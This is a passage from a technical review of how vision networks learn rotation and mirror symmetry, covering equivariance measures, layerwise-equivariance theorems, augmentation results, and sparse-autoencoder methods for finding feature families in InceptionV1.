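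| Bruintjes and colleagues | hidden layers and output | whole-pixel shifts, quarter-turns | each map moves with the image and may change channel |
| Kvinge and colleagues | hidden layers and output | mostly 45° turns | each map turns with the image and keeps its channel |

Gruver and colleagues found that transformers had no disadvantage at the output, while Bruintjes and colleagues found one in the early and middle layers. Both findings can be true because they concern different parts of the network. Motyka also reports that the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer were about as invariant to shifts at the output as the convolutional networks.

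The measurement may have put the vision transformer at a disadvantage in the early layers. The transformer divides the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and its maps have one position per patch. The method rounds shifts down to whole positions, so any shift of less than 16 pixels becomes zero, and the transformer is then scored on whether its map stays the same. The early layers of a convolutional network have much finer maps, so rounding affects them less. But rounding can't fully explain the difference, because the transformer also scored lower for quarter-turns, which need no rounding.

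The results on model size also conflict. Gruver and colleagues found that larger models were more equivariant, with more consistent outputs on ImageNet, whereas Bruintjes and colleagues found that wider models had less equivariant hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and about the same invariance at the output. CutMix lowered the middle-layer equivariance score in one study. In the other, it was used along with other changes in a training recipe that made the output more stable.

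For hidden layers, the studies by Bruintjes and Kvinge differ mainly in whether they allow a feature to move to another channel. Bruintjes and colleagues also found low same-channel scores for rotation, and most of the equivariance they found was between channels. In their experiments, rotating the digits made little difference before the last layers, which fits the flat curves of Kvinge and colleagues. Together, the results suggest that early layers learn approximate rotated copies whatever the task, and that invariance to rotation forms mostly near the output when the task calls for it.

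### A measure without an assumed rule

In October 2026, Schlesinger and colleagues proposed two measures that require no assumption about how channels move. If a layer is equivariant, one can calculate its response to the transformed image from its response to the original, and the reverse. Normalised mutual information expresses this as a number,

NMI(Y, Y′) = 2·I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)),

where Y and Y′ are the responses to the original and the transformed images, H measures how varied a set of responses is, and I measures how much one reveals about the other. The value is 1 if each determines the other exactly. Anything lower rules out exact equivariance.

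Schlesinger and colleagues tried this on all 65,536 images of 4 × 4 black or white pixels. For an edge filter much like R, the value was 0.195 after a quarter-turn and 1 after a half-turn. A half-turn only reverses the sign of the response, just as L is the negative of R, and the measure detected this relation although nobody had specified it. The method doesn't work on real networks, because their activations can take so many different values that even randomly paired responses appear to determine each other.

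For real networks, they use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares relations between images. One calculates the similarity of every pair of images from a layer's activations, does the same for the transformed images, and compares the two tables of similarities, K and K′:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ K′ᵢⱼ²).

Both tables are first centred, so that their rows and columns average zero. Suppose two images produce the activations (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 0). Multiplying these position by position and adding the results gives 3. If turning both images moves every activation one place to the right, the total is still 3. CKA is therefore 1 for any layer whose activations change places in the same way for every image. It is also 1 for any other orthogonal transformation (one that preserves lengths and angles), which includes those in the usual equivariant networks.

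Schlesinger and colleagues compared CKA with a version of the local equivariance error on sets of points in a plane. Lower values mean more equivariance in both columns:

| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| rotation symmetry built in | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| ordinary, trained on rotated examples | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| ordinary, trained without them | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| ordinary, untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

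The local equivariance error ranks the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first, because it assumes the wrong rule for how the features transform and because an untrained network's features hardly change with the input. This is a serious objection to using the measure on hidden layers whose rule is unknown, but it doesn't affect Gruver and colleagues' results on classifier outputs, where the right rule is known.

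Schlesinger and colleagues then applied CKA to ordinary networks on tasks including image recognition, colourising grey photographs and predicting fluid flow. Training on rotated examples made the last layer more equivariant in most cases. Colourising was the exception, perhaps because it depends more on texture than on position.

A high CKA value can't confirm that a layer has learned a symmetry. The raw pixels of an image already have a CKA of exactly 1 under quarter-turns, because turning an image only rearranges its pixels. A layer that copied its input would score perfectly without any feature families, much as the random invertible matrix did with the fitted maps of Lenc and Vedaldi. Low values are more informative, though a layer may also score low because its activations change in an orderly way that isn't orthogonal.

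CKA also fails to detect aliasing. When Schlesinger and colleagues reduced the resolution of an equivariant network's maps by dropping positions, the true equivariance error rose by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217. When they blurred the maps first, the error was 0.153. CKA stayed at about 0.999 throughout. Assessing both whether a network's features turn together and how precisely they do so requires more than one measure.

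## When and why training produces symmetric layers

Kvinge and colleagues computed (x + y)/2 in two steps, first taking (x, y) to (2x, y) and then taking a pair (a, b) to (a + 2b)/4. Both steps are equivariant if the operation on the middle pair may rescale the two numbers as well as swap them. Swapping x and y changes the middle pair from (2x, y) to (2y, x), so (a, b) becomes (2b, a/2). Doing this twice restores the original pair, and the second step gives the same result for both pairs, since (2b + 2·a/2)/4 = (a + 2b)/4.

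A network is layerwise equivariant if one can choose how each transformation g acts on every hidden layer so that each layer f satisfies f(g·x) = g·f(x). Building the symmetry into each layer excludes little that training could have used if every network that is equivariant as a whole must also be layerwise equivariant, but it rules out any good networks that reach a symmetric result through asymmetric layers.

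### Which operations a hidden layer allows

*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) studies this question for ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. An operation on a layer's neurons has to give the same result whether it is applied before or after ReLU. Swapping neurons and multiplying them by positive numbers both meet this condition, but mixing them does not. For example, replacing the activations (1, −1) with their sum and difference gives (0, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), whose sum and difference are (1, 1).

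A known lemma, for which Bökman and Kahl give an elementary proof, states that the only invertible linear operations that commute with ReLU are permutations, positive rescaling, and combinations of the two. If a ReLU network is layerwise equivariant, transforming the input can therefore only swap the activations of its neurons, apart from rescaling, as happens in a feature family.

They then prove that symmetry of the whole implies symmetry of each layer for one small class of networks,

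f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x),

where W₁ and W₂ are square, invertible matrices. Because one can undo both matrices, the condition on f becomes a condition on ReLU alone, and the lemma settles it. Image classifiers are far from this class, since they have many layers and discard most of the information in the image.

### Symmetric networks with asymmetric layers

Without invertible matrices, the implication can fail. Bökman and Kahl's example is a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron:

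f(x₁, x₂) = 0·ReLU(1·x₁ + 0·x₂).

The output is always zero, so swapping the inputs doesn't change it. But the hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁) before the swap and ReLU(x₂) after it, and no operation can turn the first into the second, because x₁ doesn't determine x₂. The first layer is therefore not equivariant, although the network is. Changing the 1 to a 0 makes the layer equivariant without affecting the output. The example is artificial, but ReLU networks are known to contain "dead" neurons whose output is always zero.

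Another of Bökman and Kahl's examples, which matters more for design, shows that a small network without equivariant layers can do better on a symmetric task than one with them. Elesedy and Zaidi had asked whether this was possible. Suppose that every picture in some class contains arrows pointing both left and right. A detector for left-pointing arrows is then enough to recognise the class, and it works equally well on the mirrored pictures. A layerwise equivariant network needs detectors for both directions, and the second one uses up a neuron that could have detected something else. But the single detector is invariant only on pictures of this kind, and it would respond differently to a lone arrow and its mirror image.

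### The mirrored twin

Bökman and Kahl conjecture that most larger convolutional networks will end up close to networks with mirror symmetry built in if they are trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, on data in which mirrored images are as common as the originals.

Their argument compares a network that has random initial weights with a copy in which every filter is mirrored. The original is trained on a sequence of photographs, and the copy on the mirror images of the same photographs. Each training step changes the copy's filters in the mirrored way, so after training they are still mirror images of the original's. This is slightly inexact in networks that skip positions, because they usually start counting at the left edge of the image. If mirrored photographs are equally common, training is as likely to produce the copy as the original.

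The next step relies on the permutation conjecture, which Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2022. It concerns two networks of the same design, trained on the same data. After renumbering the neurons of one of them, one should be able to average the two sets of weights and get a network that performs about as well as either. Applied to the twins, this suggests that renumbering the original's neurons has nearly the same effect as mirroring its filters:

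K(T(a)→T(b)) ≈ T·K(a→b).

This is the rule for symmetric weights from the reading of circuits, with T as the mirroring.

The argument has two gaps. Two networks may average well without having nearly equal weights. The argument also assumes that the renumbering swaps neurons in pairs, so that applying it twice restores the original order. Bökman and Kahl find this assumption intuitive but point out that it could fail if several filters are nearly equal.

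### Mirrored filters in VGG11

They tested the conjecture on VGG11, an older convolutional classifier, using CIFAR-10. They trained one version on photographs flipped horizontally at random, and another with a penalty for giving different outputs for a photograph and its mirror image. After training, they mirrored all the filters and looked for the reordering that best matched them to the originals, based on the filters' responses to images.

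With the penalty, each of the 64 filters in the first layer was either nearly mirror-symmetric or nearly the mirror image of another filter in that layer. With flips alone, the pairs were still recognisable but matched less closely.

To test a whole network, they renumbered the mirrored copy's neurons, averaged its weights with those of the original, and calculated the barrier,

(mean accuracy of the two networks − accuracy of the averaged network) / mean accuracy of the two networks.

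If a network and its mirrored copy each get 90% right and the averaged network gets 81%, the barrier is 0.1. With exact mirror symmetry, the renumbered copy would be identical to the original, so the barrier would be zero. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the barrier was lower between a network and its mirrored copy than between two separately trained networks. This supports the conjecture, although features that look much the same in a mirror, such as round blobs, already make a network easier to match to its mirrored copy.

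The method for finding the renumbering is imperfect, so it may cause some of the remaining mismatch. Bökman and Kahl tested only horizontal mirroring, which is easier for a network to learn than rotation because each filter needs at most one partner.

### The identifiability theorem

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti, Bökman et al., January 2026) proves a much more general result. If a network is equivariant as a whole and its weights are identifiable, then it is also layerwise equivariant. Weights are identifiable if the function they compute determines them, apart from changes in one layer that the next layer undoes. Renumbering the neurons is such a change, and some activation functions also allow rescaling or reversing signs.

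A fully connected classifier that is invariant to mirroring shows how the proof works, if renumbering is the only allowed change:

1. Mirror the weights of every first-layer neuron. The new network's response to an image is the old network's response to the mirrored image.
2. Since the old network is invariant, the two networks compute the same function.
3. Since the weights are identifiable, the new network must be the old one with the neurons of each hidden layer renumbered.
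4. In the first layer, renumbering therefore has the same effect as mirroring, so each neuron either has a mirrored partner or is its own mirror image.
5. The later weights did not change in step 1, so the renumbering must leave them as they are. This gives W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)), the rule for tied weights.

The definition also requires the renumbering to be unique. Mirroring twice restores the original weights, so applying the renumbering twice must restore the original order. This closes the second gap in the argument about twins for exactly symmetric networks with identifiable weights.

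Neurons that play no active role need separate treatment. Shahverdi and colleagues give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = −2·σ(x₁ + x₂) + 0·σ(2x₁ + 3x₂),

where σ is the activation function. Swapping the inputs doesn't change f. The second hidden neuron, however, has no partner that computes σ(3x₁ + 2x₂), so the first layer isn't equivariant. Its weights, 2 and 3, are not identifiable either, because any other numbers would give the same output. Replacing them with zeros leaves f unchanged and makes both layers equivariant. The theorem allows for this by looking for identifiable weights in a smaller network inside the larger one, without the inactive neurons and with only one copy of any duplicates.

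### Where the assumption holds

The theorem's scope depends on which networks have identifiable weights. Mathematicians have proved that fully connected networks do, allowing for inactive neurons, when the activation function is the S-shaped function tanh, one of a family of similar functions, or a sufficiently high power. Shahverdi and colleagues conjecture that the same is true for many more activation functions.

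For deep ReLU networks, the question is open. One obstacle is the identity

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

In a ReLU layer, two neurons with opposite weights can together pass a number through unchanged, so there are more ways to compute the same function. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so nobody has proved that the theorem applies to it. The theory also doesn't cover the skip connections in ResNet-50, which add a layer's input to its output.

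Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. Some networks classified the images, and others were autoencoders, which reproduce their input. The first activation function was either tanh or GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Training included mirrored images and, in its second half, a penalty on outputs that departed from mirror symmetry.

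In the tanh networks, many first-layer filters had a partner that was their mirror image, sometimes with the sign reversed, and others were symmetric themselves. This fits the theorem well, since tanh allows exactly these swaps and sign changes. In the GELU networks, especially the autoencoder, many filters had a negated copy instead. Like ReLU, GELU satisfies f(x) − f(−x) = x, so a filter and its negated copy can together pass a value through unchanged, which is useful for reproducing an image.

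They also fitted a matrix that predicts a layer's response to a mirrored input from its response to the original, and tested it on new noise images. The table gives the median relative error:

| Network | First layer, left-right | First layer, up-down | After second set of weights, left-right | After second set of weights, up-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoencoder, tanh | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.022 | 0.13 |
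| autoencoder, GELU | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| classifier, tanh | 0.077 | 0.48 | 0.054 | 0.38 |
| classifier, GELU | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.064 | 0.42 |

A good fit isn't automatic here, because the layer's 64 neurons take 588 numbers as input and so lose some of the information in the image. It would be automatic if the layer kept all of it, as with the fitted maps of Lenc and Vedaldi. The penalty covered only left-right mirroring, so the up-down columns serve as a comparison. The GELU networks fit much better after the second set of weights, probably because they need two sets to pass numbers through unchanged.

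Another autoencoder had a layer with eight attention heads, each of which combines information from different parts of the image. When the image was mirrored, most heads mirrored their pattern of attention, and two also exchanged roles. Feature swapping may therefore not be limited to single neurons.

The theorem requires exact equivariance, but these networks were only approximately equivariant. It doesn't limit how asymmetric the layers of an approximately equivariant network can be. The experiments suggest the layers stay close to symmetric, but the researchers explicitly trained the networks for symmetry and chose a strong penalty on large weights to make the filters more distinct.

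### What the constraint can still exclude

Shahverdi and colleagues conclude that designing equivariant layers is the only way to construct an equivariant network. This is true when the symmetry is exact and the weights are identifiable. However, the theorem doesn't determine how many neurons in a layer come in pairs and how many are individually symmetric, which a designer usually fixes in advance.

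Suppose a 64-neuron layer would learn 40 symmetric filters and 12 mirrored pairs. A layer built from 32 mirrored pairs can't hold these features, because each symmetric filter would take up a whole pair. It would need 52 pairs, or 104 neurons. A wide enough network can still represent every symmetric function under this constraint, but at a fixed width the constraint can exclude good solutions. Shahverdi and colleagues say their results don't show whether building a symmetry in is better than learning it. The theorem doesn't address how training finds the weights, for example, which is what Xie and Smidt's false minima concern.

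### Waves from invariance

In some networks, invariance even determines the shape of the features. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the weights of a network that is invariant to a finite group are the waves into which the Fourier transform decomposes a signal.

A simple example has four inputs in a circle and a neuron whose output depends only on the absolute value of their weighted sum, with complex weights. Shifting the inputs by one place has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so if the neuron is invariant to shifts, the shifted weights compute the same function as the originals. Under the theorem's conditions, the two sets of weights can differ only by a factor c with absolute value 1. Four shifts restore the original weights, so c⁴ = 1 and c must be 1, i, −1 or −i. Each value gives one wave, and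 the four waves make up the Fourier transform.

For one of these values, the weights are (1, −i, −1, i), which are equivalent to two real filters, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 1). The filters output 3 and −1 for the inputs (3, 1, 0, 0), and −1 and −3 for the shifted inputs (0, 3, 1, 0). The squares of the outputs sum to 10 in both cases. The two filters are shifted copies of one wave, so here invariance at the output leads to a small feature family.

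The proof covers deep networks only if the first layer has complex weights that meet further conditions, and ordinary networks have real weights. It also yields waves that extend over the whole input, while the Gabor filters of image networks cover a small patch. Marchetti and colleagues say the theory would have to be extended to include such local filters. Their result for approximate symmetry is that if a network is invariant enough, the group it has learned can still be recovered from its weights. In experiments with groups of six and eight transformations, they usually recovered the correct group even when the data was quite noisy.

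### Symmetric images

All these theorems assume a network that is already symmetric as a whole, so they don't explain why training would produce one. They also don't cover the rotated families in InceptionV1, which formed even though the training photographs were mostly upright and the network's task didn't require rotation invariance.

One informal explanation is that the families follow the statistics of images. Small patches contain edges at every angle, while whole objects are usually upright but may face left or right. The argument about twins makes part of this precise. Bökman and Kahl say it works equally well for quarter-turns, but turned photographs must then be as common as upright ones. Patches come closer to this than whole photographs do, but Bökman and Kahl's conjecture doesn't cover a network that is symmetric only in its early layers. Symmetric statistics are also not always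 enough. In Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments, shifted copies of a filter formed only when the images also had sharp edges.

### Augmented training

Augmentation makes the data symmetric by design, so it is easier to analyse. For linear models, mathematicians have proved in several settings that augmentation and built-in symmetry are equivalent. Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, give an example in which one can follow the weights. The model predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and training minimises the squared error on every example in all three cyclic orders. Split the weights into their average and the departures from it. In the limit of very small training steps, the departures follow

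d/dt (departures) = −2β · (departures),

where β is positive as soon as the inputs in some example are unequal. If the weights start at (5, 2, −1), the average is 2 and the departures are (3, 0, −3). They shrink to (1.5, 0, −1.5), then (0.75, 0, −0.75), and so on towards zero, so the weights become equal. Because all three shrink at the same rate, the ratio

(w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃)

stays at 1/3 throughout. Such a conserved quantity limits the paths that training can take, and this one exists only because the data are symmetric.

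Gallev and colleagues found that symmetric data can also create conserved quantities in other networks trained with squared error, including a simplified form of attention. For a class of losses that includes the logistic loss, which is common in classification, symmetric data create none for almost all starting weights if the symmetry group is finite. The proof requires smooth networks, which excludes those with ReLU. It shows that symmetric data don't restrict the path of training through conserved quantities, but it doesn't establish whether training ends at symmetric weights.

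The guarantees are weaker for single nonlinear networks than for linear models. A network that starts out exactly equivariant stays so under fully augmented training, but random initial weights are almost never equivariant. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) show in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* that combining augmentation with a regularisation penalty during training can produce an equivariant network.

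Ensembles, which average the outputs of many separately trained networks, have a stronger guarantee. Gerken and Kessel proved in 2024 that augmentation makes the average equivariant if the networks are infinitely wide. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends this to networks of any width. The argument again relies on the twin network. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 3 and its mirror image a score of 1. An equally likely twin gives them 1 and 3, so both images average 2. The random initial weights must not favour any orientation, and the architecture must have room for the transformed filters. If a quarter-turn changes the outline of a filter, the turned filter doesn't fit and the guarantee fails.

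The theorem covers the average over all possible initial weights, which a finite ensemble only approximates. Because it holds for every input and at every moment of training, even before the first step, when the networks have learned nothing, we can infer little from it about the features inside any one network. Extending the result from the ensemble to mirrored pairs in a single network requires assuming that the twins are nearly the same network with its neurons renumbered, which remains a conjecture.

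### Pressure to compress

Training often includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which can also favour symmetry. Suppose a linear model of a symmetric task gives two interchangeable inputs the weights 5 and 3. By Elesedy and Zaidi's averaging result, weights of 4 and 4 fit symmetric data at least as well, and they reduce the sum of squares from 34 to 32. The same penalty can remove inactive neurons. In Shahverdi and colleagues' example, if the network already fits the data perfectly, only the penalty acts on the weights 2 and 3, so they shrink towards zero and the first layer becomes equivariant.

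The first argument doesn't carry over to deep networks, because averaging the weights of two networks generally doesn't average their outputs. Having too few neurons may also make a network less symmetric. In Bökman and Kahl's example with the arrows, a small network does better without the second copy. However, narrower networks kept more of the shift symmetry that convolution provides.

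## Whether analysis tools can find the families without changing the network

Feature families save researchers work only once they have been found. Olah and colleagues found theirs by examining neurons one at a time. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) also lists the orientation of curves among the properties that researchers had identified by hand, as well as others such as the number of people in a picture. In an equivariant architecture, the families are known from the design, which is one argument for building symmetries in. That argument is much weaker if software can sort the features of an ordinary network into families.

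### Curve features in the gaps

The ten curve neurons of mixed3b leave some orientations uncovered. In June 2024, Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to look for curve features at the missing orientations. Gorton trained it on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, sampling positions with large activations more often because most positions show background and produce small ones.

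Gorton then repeated the earlier test with drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that no neuron covered.

Neuron 359 of mixed3b shows how a family member can go unnoticed. It responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on active features. As the penalty rose, the feature for both orientations weakened and the other two grew stronger. The neuron therefore seems to represent two curve features.

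Some apparent exceptions within a family may have the same explanation. Neuron 376 detects boundaries but prefers those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. The neuron may therefore look like an irregular copy of a boundary detector because it contributes to both a regular copy and another feature.

Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and gives examples instead of a systematic count. The mixed3b autoencoder also used only the neurons with 5 × 5 filters. A later run on the whole layer showed that many features are spread over neurons with different filter sizes. Curve features were among those most concentrated in the 5 × 5 neurons, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

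A sparse autoencoder produces a longer and cleaner list of features, but doesn't show which of them are copies of each other. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied the method to five later layers and found separate features for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both feed a feature for animal faces in the next layer, much as in the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced through neurons. But a person still had to notice that the left- and right-facing features were mirror images.

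### A dictionary with one block per rotation

Gorton's group crosscoder, published in October 2024, automates this comparison. It adapts the crosscoder, a method that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues developed for language models in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers at once from one list of features, so a feature that persists through ten layers appears once instead of ten times. Lindsey and colleagues point out that training a separate autoencoder for each layer and matching the features afterwards is difficult in practice, partly because sparse autoencoder training involves chance.

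Gorton replaced the layers with transformed versions of the same image. The method works as follows:

1. Turn each image to 16 angles, 22.5° apart, and do the same with its mirror image, which gives 32 versions.
2. Run all 32 through the network and record the activations of mixed3b at the same point of the scene. Turning the grid of activations back makes the points line up. (Gorton uses only points inside a circle, because the corners of the image leave the frame when it turns.)
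3. Train a dictionary to predict all 32 sets of activations from those of the original image alone.

For every transformation g, the prediction has the form

a(g·x) ≈ b(g) + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ(g),

where a(g·x) is the set of activations for the transformed image and b(g) is a constant. The strength fᵢ(x) of each feature is the same in all 32 predictions. The feature's dictionary vector consists of 32 blocks dᵢ(g), one for each transformation.

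The four edge filters from the earlier example show why this helps. Suppose the features are perfect edges and the only transformations are quarter-turns. In each block below, only one of the filters R, U, L and D is active, and the table gives its name, so R stands for the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and U for (0, 1, 0, 0):

| Feature | Image at 0° | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | Turned 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
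| bright on the right | R | U | L | D |
| bright at the top | U | L | D | R |

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has only the first column. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) are perpendicular and give no sign that the features are related. In the group crosscoder, moving every block in the first row one place to the left, with the first block going to the end, gives the second row. Rotating a feature therefore shifts its blocks. Mirroring a feature swaps the 16 blocks for rotations with the 16 for mirror images, and reverses the order within one half because a mirror reverses the direction of rotation.

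To compare two features, Gorton tries all 32 rearrangements and keeps the best match:

S(i, j) = the largest cos(dᵢ, g·dⱼ) over all g,

where cos is the cosine similarity. For the two edge features above, plain cosine similarity is 0 and S is 1.

Gorton then plotted the features with UMAP, a method designed to place points with many coordinates on a plane while keeping similar ones close together. The features formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had proposed for this layer. Some clusters also had an internal order. For example, the features for divots and corners ran from angular to curved. A UMAP plot for an ordinary sparse autoencoder showed some structure within families such as the curve detectors, but the families blurred into one another.

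This comparison is biased towards the group crosscoder because its plot used S, which brings rotated copies together by design, while the ordinary autoencoder's plot used plain cosine similarity. Gorton had earlier tried recording how an ordinary autoencoder's features respond to every transformed image and rearranging those responses in the same way. That would have been a fairer comparison, but the results were left out. Agreement with the older families is also a weak test, since the researchers who sorted the neurons by hand regarded many of their categories as conveniences.

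The blocks also show how far a feature must turn before it repeats. No row of the table above contains two equal blocks, so each edge feature repeats only after 360°. A line feature would have equal blocks at 0° and 180°. Gorton plotted the similarity between all pairs of blocks for three features of decreasing curvature. The curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while the line feature also matched itself after a half-turn.

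These results cover one layer of one network, and most of the evidence is visual. Gorton doesn't report what share of features belongs to a family, or how accurately the crosscoder predicts the activations for rotated images. The user must also choose the transformations in advance, and more transformations make the dictionary larger. With 480 neurons and 32 transformations, each feature has a dictionary vector of 15,360 numbers.

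### One matrix for a quarter-turn

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the growing dictionary by describing the rotation once for the whole layer. If g is a quarter-turn and p is the number of quarter-turns, they assume

a(gᵖ·x) ≈ Mᵖ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

The features and their strengths stay the same when the image turns, and a single learned matrix M turns all the dictionary vectors together. For R, U, L and D, M would move each response to the next slot. If the symmetry includes flips, a second matrix handles them.

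They fitted M separately from the autoencoder and measured R², the share of the variation in the turned image's activations that it accounts for. As a baseline, they assumed that the activations don't change at all:

| Network | Images | R² assuming no change | R² with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| small convolutional autoencoder | drawn shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 |
| small fully connected autoencoder | drawn shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 |
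| vision transformer | drawn shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 |
| ConvNeXt | galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 |
| vision transformer | blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 |

M works very well for the two small networks. For the others, the final values are high largely because the activations barely change. On galaxies, the baseline leaves 9.2% of the variation unexplained and M leaves 5.8%, so M accounts for little more than a third of what the rotation changes. On blood cells, it accounts for about half. A good fit also doesn't prove that a layer contains feature families, as the objection to Lenc and Vedaldi's fitted maps showed.

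The autoencoder learns to give the same features for every orientation of an image. In the simplest version, it receives the activations for a rotated image and is trained to reconstruct the activations for the original. One feature therefore replaces the rotated copies in a family, and M produces the other copies.

Erdogan and Lucic tested the features with probes, which are simple classifiers that answer a question from a few features. There were 180 yes-or-no questions about the drawn shapes. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. They are averages over the three networks that processed these images, for quarter-turn symmetry and the simplest version of the method:

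| Question about a given shape | 1 feature, ordinary | 1 feature, equivariant | 16 features, ordinary | 16 features, equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in the image? | 0.343 | 0.432 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| Is it in a given orientation? | 0.081 | 0.450 | 0.806 | 0.891 |
| Is it in a given position? | 0.017 | 0.112 | 0.629 | 0.665 |
| Is it in a given orientation and position? | 0.007 | 0.096 | 0.689 | 0.736 |

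The advantage is largest when the probe gets only one feature, as expected if an ordinary autoencoder splits each shape into four rotated versions. However, the equivariant version has to apply M the right number of times before the probe can predict orientation or position. That number depends on how far the image has been turned, which the ordinary autoencoder isn't told and can get only from the activations. The jump from 0.081 to 0.450 may therefore come partly from this extra information.

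The tests on photographs avoid the problem, because the type of a galaxy or a blood cell doesn't depend on its angle and the probes used the features without M. The equivariant autoencoders again gave the most accurate probes. On galaxies, these probes were as accurate as probes that used the network's own activations.

They reconstructed those activations less accurately than ordinary autoencoders, though, on both galaxies and blood cells. On drawn shapes, they did worse for the vision transformer but tended to do better for the two small networks. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean more useful features. This is a fair warning, but the trade-off in these tests comes partly from the method's design, because removing orientation means reconstructing less of the activations but helps with questions where orientation is irrelevant.

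Merging can also hide differences between copies from someone reading the network. If one copy in a family has an exception that the others lack, a single feature and a single matrix can't represent it, so the exception becomes part of the reconstruction error. Erdogan and Lucic compared their method with group crosscoders and found more useful features with fewer parameters, but they did not test whether it recovers the known families of InceptionV1.

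### A circle instead of separate copies

Gorton's method and that of Erdogan and Lucic both need a list of transformations. In June 2026, Fel and colleagues, in *Structuring Sparsity*, described a method that finds the curve family without one. They replaced the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of directions:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼDⱼ.

Each Dⱼ is a block of perpendicular directions, and zⱼ contains one number, positive or negative, for each direction. Only a few blocks can be active at once. The length of zⱼ measures how strongly a feature is present, and the individual numbers specify which version is present.

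Suppose a network stores the orientation θ of a curve as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). A block of two directions can represent every point exactly. An ordinary sparse autoencoder that activates one feature at a time approximates each point with the nearest of its fixed directions. If ten of these are evenly spaced around the circle, the nearest is at most 18° away, and the approximation loses only about 3% of the squared length on average. With twenty, it loses less than 1%. The autoencoder would thus split this single circle into ten or twenty curve detectors, depending on its size and settings.

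Fel and colleagues argue that this is what happened in InceptionV1, and that the many curve features are an artifact of the method. One of their blocks, with 16 directions, stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. As the curve turned through 360°, the block's contribution to the activations traced a closed path, which they split into harmonics:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ).

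Here m₀, a_ω and b_ω are constant vectors. The first harmonic (ω = 1) completes one cycle per turn of the curve, the second completes two, and so on. The first three harmonics account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together.

Any closed path can be split into harmonics, so the higher ones could be noise. To test this, Fel and colleagues kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength, and passed the result through the same block:

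| Harmonic | Repeats after | Network's raw response | Block | Block with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 180° | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 120° | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 90° | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% |

With noise, the variance spreads over hundreds of harmonics, and the second harmonic gets less than 1/400 of its measured share. The higher harmonics therefore come from the network, not from the block or the noise.

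This baseline doesn't distinguish one circle from a set of separate copies, because separate copies produce higher harmonics too. Take any number of curve neurons that have the same bell-shaped tuning curve around different preferred angles. If the bell has a standard deviation of σ (in radians), the variance in harmonic ω is proportional to

exp(−ω²σ²).

For a standard deviation of 20°, the first four harmonics get 43%, 30%, 16% and 7%. These shares are close to those for the raw response in the table, so the measured harmonics are about what a family of rotated copies would produce.

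The same activity can be described neuron by neuron or as one feature with an angle. As a curve rotates, activity passes from one neuron to the next, and the layer's activations as a whole move along a closed path. The single-feature description is shorter and makes the neurons' uneven spacing less puzzling, since several neurons can together encode an angle that none of them prefers. When the image rotates by an angle α, the two coordinates of harmonic ω rotate by ωα, as features do in a steerable network.

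The individual neurons still matter for how the network computes, because ReLU acts on each one separately and, by the lemma Bökman and Kahl use, does not allow mixing them. The directions within a block are not special in this way, because one can rotate them freely without changing what the block represents. I therefore find Fel and colleagues convincing when they call the number of features in a sparse autoencoder an artifact, but the ten curve neurons are not an artifact of the tool, since training produced them before anyone applied one.

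It is also unknown whether later layers of InceptionV1 use the angle as a single quantity. Changing the block's coordinates and observing the effect on later neurons would test this. Fel and colleagues changed the coordinates of a block for pretzels in SDXL, an image generator, and the pretzel in the picture changed. For the curves, they report only responses to drawings.

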